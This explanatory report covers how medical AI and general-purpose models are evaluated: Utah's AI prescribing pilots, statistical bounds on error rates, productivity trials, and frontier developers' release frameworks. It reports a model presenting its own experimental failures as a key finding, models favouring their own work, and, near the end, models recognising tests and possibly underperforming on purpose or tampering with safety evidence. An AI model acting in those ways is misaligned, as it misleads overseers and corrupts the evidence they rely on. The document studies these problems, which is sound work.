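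The trial measured the software's accuracy, not its effect on patients' eyesight. That is easier to accept for retinopathy than for sepsis alerts, because doctors already had treatments that prevent blindness from retinopathy, and many people with diabetes were missing their eye examinations. Patients flagged by the software still have to see a specialist. The FDA also required clinical performance data for later devices of the same kind, so competitors seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with IDx-DR could not rely on similarity alone.

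### NICE's tiers

NICE's evidence standards framework, revised in 2022 to cover AI, sorts digital health products by what they do. Tier A covers products that help run a service, such as scheduling software. Tier B covers those that inform people or help them communicate, and tier C covers those that diagnose, treat or guide care. All companies have to describe their product and its value, but only those with tier C products have to supply studies of effectiveness.

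The framework is guidance for the people who choose products for the health service, and a company can legally sell a product that does not meet it. Its tiers are also broad. Tier C would include both software that marks polyps for an endoscopist and software that decides on its own who can skip a colonoscopy, despite the difference in risk.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can waive one of its own rules for a named company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. The agency that regulates the field has to agree. The office says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm and when that harm would be harder to undo.

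Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks a national prescription database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

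Doctronic had little evidence on prescription renewals when it applied. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which Doctronic's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis agreed in 81%. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days, so the pilot itself had to produce most of the evidence.

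Physicians were to review the first 250 patients before the prescription went out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After that, they would check a random sample of about 10%. The state has since changed the first step to require 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can advance. This was an improvement because the original 250 renewals, spread over 190 medicines, averaged fewer than two each, and a few very common drugs could have supplied most of them.

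Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed suspension.

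The state declined. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the ordinary standard of care. This was a good answer for the first phase, but it did not settle whether the system should ever move to the next one.

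Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed part of the doctors' case. It compares the information available to Doctronic, mainly a list of dispensed drugs, with a full medical record, which may show failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not to require it. It argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record, and that a covering clinician often approves them from a queue with limited review. But it also conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor meets the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic handles.

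The office also proposed new conditions for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, Doctronic would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. These changes came from clinicians who read the list and knew the drugs. A count of errors in the first few hundred renewals might not have revealed the danger for years.

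About three months after the launch, the office reported in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. None of the reported disagreements between the system and its supervisors rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

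### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face, asks structured questions and can prescribe creams and gels, but not pills, for acne that isn't severe. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The system chooses from treatments approved in advance. Certain facts, such as pregnancy, are "hard stops" that require it to refuse or hand over the case.

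Utah's pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, uses similar stages:

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription first | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
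| Checks a sample | About 10% | Monthly | Weekly |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The figures in the table are Bruce's. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. The state's FAQ mentions two physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and then a monthly check of at least 10% of cases. It also makes progress conditional on at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". That is a better rule than a patient count alone, which a system could reach while performing badly.

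Legion must meet higher thresholds. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion renews existing treatments, yet its thresholds are higher than those for a system that starts new ones, even though the state promises closer scrutiny of new prescriptions. The difference makes sense if the state sets thresholds by potential harm, since a poor choice of acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong decision about an antidepressant.

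Federal law remains unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system would be hard to fit into the exemption for software that advises clinicians, because it deals with patients and will eventually prescribe before any clinician reviews the decision. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

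### What a run of correct cases can show

Suppose that physicians review the first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, and simple arithmetic shows how far above. If the system errs at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

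The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's and Legion's first stages) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (end of Legion's second stage) | 0.24% | 24 |

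AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, chatted with 98 patients, and none of the chats was stopped. This gives an upper bound of 3/98, or about 3.1%, on the share of chats that would need stopping, so a clinic could not rule out a rate of roughly one in 33. The bound does not cover the smaller errors that supervisors corrected.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% after 100 cases. Some disagreement is likely, since Nolla says clinicians agreed with just over 96% of its system's earlier recommendations. Legion's first bar allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. Its second allows at most nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%. Small samples can also let through systems that fall below the bar. If Utah applied its 95% bar to 100 patients, a system whose true agreement rate was 93%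 would pass about 29% of the time.

Whether a 3% error rate is tolerable depends on the error. It may be tolerable for acne cream, especially if the alternative is no treatment, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner. Showing that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without one, many more than any of these early stages includes.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may approve it too readily, and some errors become apparent only when a side effect appears weeks later. If reviewers catch half the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 6% after 100 patients. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by comparing the software with an independent reading of better images. Utah could similarly have a second physician choose the treatment in a sample of cases before seeing the AI's choice.

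The early results also apply to future patients only if those patients resemble the early ones. The Utah office acknowledges that people choose to use Doctronic and that nobody knows how this skews the results. Errors can also be concentrated in one group. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the system treats all five correctly, the exact upper bound on the error rate for such patients is 45%.

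The same problem affects the hard-stop rule, because only patients who should trigger a stop can test it. If 15 of 300 applicants are pregnant or have another condition that rules out treatment, and the system stops all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such people. The state could get a tighter bound without risk to anyone by running hundreds of invented cases through the system.

Once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, rare faults take a long time to find. If a fault affects one prescription in 1,000 and physicians check 10%, they will see it on average once in every 10,000 prescriptions, by which time it will have affected about ten patients. Complaints and pharmacists' queries may reveal it sooner. A software update can also introduce new faults, and a clean record from before the update is not evidence against them.

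### Phases and levels of autonomy

Utah's stages resemble the phases of drug testing, and some researchers want all medical AI to go through similar ones. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park et al., 2020) proposed five phases. In the first, developers study users' needs and build the system. In the next four, they test its technical performance and safety, try it with the intended users in a medical setting, run a clinical trial, and monitor it after release. A hospital considering a new system could ask which phase the system had completed instead of comparing unlike studies.

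One objection is that software changes more often than drugs do. A company might update its model several times during a two-year trial. Restarting the trial for each version would keep improvements from patients, but approving every version without further testing would make the trial meaningless. As a compromise, a change control plan can require a quick accuracy test for small updates and a new trial for changes to what the system does or who acts on its output. Deciding which changes are small is hard, since a different image format was enough to disable the Toronto kidney model.

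Testing drugs in phases also relies on a drug's effect being fairly similar in different hospitals. The benefit of an alert depends much more on staffing and habits, as Penda found when it coached its officers. Passing a late phase in one hospital might therefore justify a short local trial in another, but not immediate use.

Other schemes grade systems by how much they do alone. The American Medical Association's billing codes separate software that detects something for a clinician (assistive), software that adds analysis (augmentative) and software that reaches its own conclusions (autonomous). At the highest autonomous level, the software begins treatment and a clinician must intervene to stop it. In Perrone's article, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares Utah's permission to a medical license and calls for standards as rigorous as those for doctors.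 The Oxford study of chatbot users showed that training and examinations would not be enough by themselves.

Autonomy on its own is a poor measure of risk. An acne app that prescribes without a doctor may be safer than software that advises a surgeon where to cut. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid that rates software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Software that treats a non-serious condition gets the same rating, the second lowest of four, as software that only informs care in a critical one. But the grid doesn't rate autonomy separately, so software that diagnoses alone can get the same rating as software whose diagnosis a doctor confirms.

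The labels can also mislead, because a physician who approves renewals from a long queue may barely look at them. A regulator could test the human check by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the physicians catch. If they catch few, the system is closer to autonomous than its label suggests and needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

There is also pressure to move up the levels. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three pilots approved in October could eventually run without human review.

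Utah's stages limit how many patients a faulty system can reach, but none resembles a phase 3 drug trial. All the requirements concern safety or agreement with physicians, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the AI. Doctronic's main promise is that easier renewals will keep people on their medicines. The state could test this by randomly offering some applicants the AI service and others help with an ordinary renewal, then comparing how many days each group went without their medicine and how many people in each needed emergency care.

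## Prospective trials of general-purpose models outside medicine

As in medicine, general-purpose models have often performed worse at real work in programming, research and laboratory biology than their test scores suggested. The gap is harder to measure than in medicine because few of the studies are randomized and the models change within months.

### Experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

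The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and they rejected more than half of its suggestions after spending time reading them.

The same models scored well on programming benchmarks, which usually run automatic tests on the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) helps explain the difference. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects by itself. The code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use, because it lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was badly written. Even code that passed would have taken a developer 20 to 30 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the whole task would take by hand.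 METR had checked that the task descriptions were clear and relied on no private information, so missing context probably doesn't explain the failures. Passing the tests was a surrogate outcome, like the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which used the AI tools of late 2025:

| Developers | AI tools | Change in task time with AI (confidence interval) |
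|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Those who returned for the second trial | Late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| New recruits in the second trial | Late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. Both new intervals include zero effect, but by a rough calculation, the change from the first trial's result to the returning developers' result is larger than chance would readily explain. Better tools are the obvious cause, though the developers had also had most of a year to practise with them.

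METR considers the new figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 7%.

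Time per task is also becoming a poor measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once. A developer who works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in two hours has saved an hour if each would have taken an hour without AI, but a trial that recorded two hours for each task would find that AI had doubled the time.

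Asking people how much AI helps them would avoid both problems, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust the answers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, while the first trial was under way, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. They were not the developers in the trial, and this second estimate was of value, not speed. Still, METR's staff, who knew about the gap between what the trial's developers believed and what the trial measured, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

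### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

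*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, held in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. A company choosing between them on the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either.

The 17-point gap is imprecise because it comes from only a handful of tasks. If there were 11 tasks again, and the difference between the models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the confidence interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. The tasks also come from one organization with its own house style. The result is better evidence that the index misses something important than of how far apart the two models would be in another office.

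None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, despite an average of 82%. A task counts as done only if the model gets everything right. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it will meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. At 65% per requirement, it will do so in about 1%. Real requirements aren't independent, and models tend to meet the easy ones and miss the same hard ones each time, which makes complete success even rarer on tasks with a hard part.

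A failure in October shows why the last few requirements matter. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and capped their output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who checked only whether the report was complete and well written could have accepted a false result. In the November round, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

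The finding that no model met the standard partly reflects how Epoch picks its tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. As long as Epoch removes the tasks that models have mastered, the test will consist of tasks they haven't. The finding also depends on the standard, since two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect from a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

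Epoch's test measures whether a model can replace an employee on a task, but not whether employees work better with one. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements might save hours, or it might take longer to repair than to write from scratch, as happened to the developers in METR's early 2025 trial. Epoch could test this by randomly assigning its staff's tasks to be done with or without a model, as METR did.

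### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more data on real use, because its researchers hand work to AI agents all day. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished these tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures by how long the task would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
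|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the doubling may not all come from better models. If agents always succeeded at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 5% of the work to 43% with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. That example is extreme, and changes in the mix could also hide improvement. OpenAI found in an earlier report, in September, that researchers were handing over more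 long and high-level tasks than before. Testing the March and October models on the same set of tasks would show how much the models themselves improved.

According to the September report, OpenAI at that time used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 20 of every 100 tasks were uncertain and agents completed 46% of the other 80, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%. Before anyone relies on such a figure, people should grade a random sample of the same tasks by hand, because Epoch found models favouring their own work.

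OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's zero are compatible. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, presumably avoiding tasks they expect an agent to fail, and they can use unpolished results that do the job. Epoch chose tasks, some of them open-ended, to represent its employees' jobs, and applied the standard it uses for finished work. A figure like OpenAI's is more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, while Epoch's is the better guide to whether an agent could fill a job.

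Neither figure shows how much faster research goes. The closest evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. But the study had no comparison group, and Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication.

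### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model that helps untrained people do laboratory work could speed up science but could also help someone misuse biology. Developers and governments have mostly assessed this ability with written questions, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that such questions cost little to run but don't show whether a model can guide a person through a complex experiment.

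*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems solved at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the same comparison in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, and the main measure was whether they completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those with models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without.

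The participants pointed to one reason for the difference when both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The researchers also suggest that the novices may have needed more training in how to use the models. If so, the trial would understate how much the same models could help better-prepared users.

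The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Only about nine people across both groups completed the sequence. By the formula used earlier for bowel cancer, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take about 320 people per group, and this trial had fewer than 80 in each. Participants with models also got further through the procedures. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

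In most of the medical trials, a result too weak to show a benefit counts against the product. In a trial of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, the same result can favor the developer, who wants to show that the model adds nothing. A small, poorly run study would then make release easier. Requiring a non-inferiority result would prevent this, because the developer would have to show that any increase in danger is below a set limit, which an imprecise study is unlikely to do. If the limit had been a 50% increase in the chance of success, this trial would have failed, since its range extends to 2.62 times.

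### What carries over from medicine

The most useful lesson from medicine is that testing a model alone leaves out the person who uses it. The laboratory novices and the Britons who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios both got little measurable benefit from models that score well when tested alone. The user matters less when an agent does the whole task, as at OpenAI, but someone still has to notice the agent's mistakes.

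Trials can be much quicker outside medicine. A trial of whether polyp detection prevents cancer would need nearly 200,000 people and ten years, whereas METR got a usable answer from 16 developers in a few months, because each task took hours and gave an immediate result. Comparing each developer's own tasks also removed most of the effect of differences between developers. But a short trial can miss harms that develop slowly. Code that works today may be hard to maintain in two years, and a researcher who delegates everything may lose skills, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did.

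Finding a comparison group is harder. A regulator can keep a new drug off the market until a trial ends, so patients in the comparison group can't buy it. General-purpose models are on sale before anyone has run such a trial, and in METR's second study the people who gained most refused to go without them. For many kinds of work, the best time for a clean comparison may be the first few months after a new ability appears. Later trials could compare a new model with the previous one, which few people would refuse to use, but they would measure only how much the new model adds.

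A single trial also covers a smaller share of a general-purpose model's uses. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, tested software built for one task, so its result applies to most of the software's uses in a screening programme. A language model has thousands of uses, and success rates in one company's research ranged from 25% to 79% by type of task. A good result in programming is therefore weak support for using the same model to review contracts, and a benchmark average across many subjects is weaker still.

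### Whether a failed trial of an old model still matters

Many AI researchers would reply that these failures reveal little about current models, and there is good evidence for this. METR's estimate went from a 19% slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, so the 2025 slowdown should not be cited as a fact about programming with AI today. On Epoch's tasks, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between October and November 2026, although the tasks may not have been identical. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects on which people judge AI work against professional work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index appeared in 2025, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports substantially higher rates for the newest models.

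But some findings go out of date more slowly than others. The 19% figure depended on models that developers no longer use. The developers also mistakenly believed they had worked faster, and a better model wouldn't obviously correct that human error. Nor would it obviously change the finding that code can pass every test and still be unusable. Progress is also uneven, as OpenAI's newer model scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, the same as its predecessor a month earlier.

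As with the test of ChatGPT Health, the objection that a trial is out of date applies equally to reassuring results. A developer who dismisses the programming trial on that ground can't consistently rely on the biology trial when deciding on a release. Using old evidence about dangerous abilities also risks the worse error, underestimating the danger, because newer models are more likely to give effective help.

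Rapid progress is therefore a reason to run trials faster and repeat them. Epoch tested a new set of models about six weeks after publishing its first round, because it already had the tasks and the grading rules. A randomized trial could similarly use a standing group of participants and a fixed set of tasks, some kept secret so that developers can't train on them. The organizers would add each new model as it came out and keep an older one in the trial for comparison. If the new model did better on the same tasks with the same kind of users, easier tasks or more practised users could not explain the improvement.

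## The evidence that decides frontier model releases today

No government agency approves new AI models before release the way the FDA approves high-risk devices. The company that built a model usually decides whether to release it, under a framework the company wrote itself. Developers mainly test whether a frontier model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. They seldom run trials of how well it does real work, whereas most medical trials test how well a treatment works.

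### How a developer reaches a decision

The process starts with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider the fourth reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had dramatically sped up AI progress.

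Staff then test how close a model comes to each threshold. In biology, they might ask it written questions about laboratory problems or see whether it helps novices with harmless tasks. They need to draw out the model's best performance, because someone planning an attack would try to do the same. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability, but such omissions can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already passed.

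If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. To guard against weapons misuse, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around such protections. It releases each new model with a system card, which reports on the model's tests, and publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months. It does a separate risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

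Outside review is required less often. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, can also request a review. Reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has normally approved it.

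Developers can also refuse outside testing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than Anthropic's current policy, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, works similarly.

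| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a safeguard | A judgement that a model has passed one of four thresholds | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
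| What happens when evidence is inconclusive | No general rule, though the company may write a risk report anyway | The company may act because it cannot rule a level out | Early-warning tests are meant to give notice before a model reaches the level |

None of the three sets a pass mark for release like the one the developers of IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, set before their trial. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024, arguing that tests chosen early could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its current policy calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This is a reasonable response to fast-changing technology, but outsiders can't know beforehand which result would stop a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's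 framework, whose sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do with inconclusive evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report, which its policy required only for models past the threshold. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra by October, so the Astra line reached the market soon after that finding.

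A developer's promises can also change. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. If it wants to proceed largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve.

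That argument has some force, but it changes what developers have to show, from a system being safe enough to its being no worse than others in use. A hospital doesn't accept a faulty alarm on that basis, even if another hospital uses a worse one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Google DeepMind's framework calls for one before the release of a model that has reached a critical level, and Anthropic says safety cases inspired parts of its own process. Here is an invented example, using the randomized trial of biology novices described earlier:

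- Claim: releasing this model will not raise a novice's chance of success at dangerous laboratory work by more than half.
- Argument: novices struggle mostly with hands-on technique, and a model that doesn't help them with harmless versions of the work won't help with the dangerous ones.
- Evidence: in the trial, novices with language models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

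Setting the case out like this makes it easier to attack than a 200-page report, because a sceptic can point to the exact step that fails. The trial, for example, was too imprecise to rule out an increase of more than 50%. The argument also depends on real attackers being no better at using the model than the volunteers were.

Safety engineers are more critical of how AI researchers have used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), argues that safety cases for frontier models borrow from established safety engineering but have significant limitations by its standards. In older industries, engineers look for hazards while designing the system, consider how its operators might contribute to an accident, and keep revising the safety case while the system is in use. A developer that starts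 writing its safety case only after training a model, with a launch date approaching, has a strong incentive to collect support for a decision it has already made.

Experience outside AI suggests that this worry is justified. In 2006 a British military Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

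### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM is the closest thing frontier developers have to CONSORT-AI, the checklist for medical AI trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and comes with a three-page template. A developer that follows it explains what a test measures, how staff ran it, how people perform on it and how the result affected the company's conclusions.

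Comparing a model's score with people's scores is especially useful because it helps show how worrying the model's score is. A score of 60% on laboratory troubleshooting would be reassuring if ordinary biology graduates scored 80%, but alarming if leading specialists scored 40%.

STREAM has the same limits as the medical checklists, so a company could follow every item and still release a dangerous model. STREAM also doesn't cover all the evidence that developers now use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that risk from automated research was low, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran the programming trials, reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. Its objections to the survey, which a benchmark checklist would not have revealed, included the sample size, the coarse questions and their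 framing.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 more favorably, finding that it generally represented its evidence clearly. Both reviews relied on non-public material that Anthropic shared with METR.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Stronger models released since then may well have closed the gap.

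A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently in one, but if it does behave better, a clean record can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenarios in which a model could sabotage its user's work, and the model never does. By the rule of three used earlier for Utah's prescriptions, the true rate is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Now suppose the model recognizes 90% of the scenarios as tests and never attempts sabotage in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, so the bound rises to 3/300, or 1%. In practice, the developer can't make this correction because it doesn't know which 300 they are.

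The same ability could distort tests of dangerous skills if a model deliberately scores low when a high score would bring restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. For models past its automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence, because those systems may have done much of the safety analysis.

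Hospitals avoid a related problem by running software silently on real cases. A developer could build its tests from real users' requests, with their permission, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. This works better for everyday tasks than for rare and dangerous situations, which developers usually have to invent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

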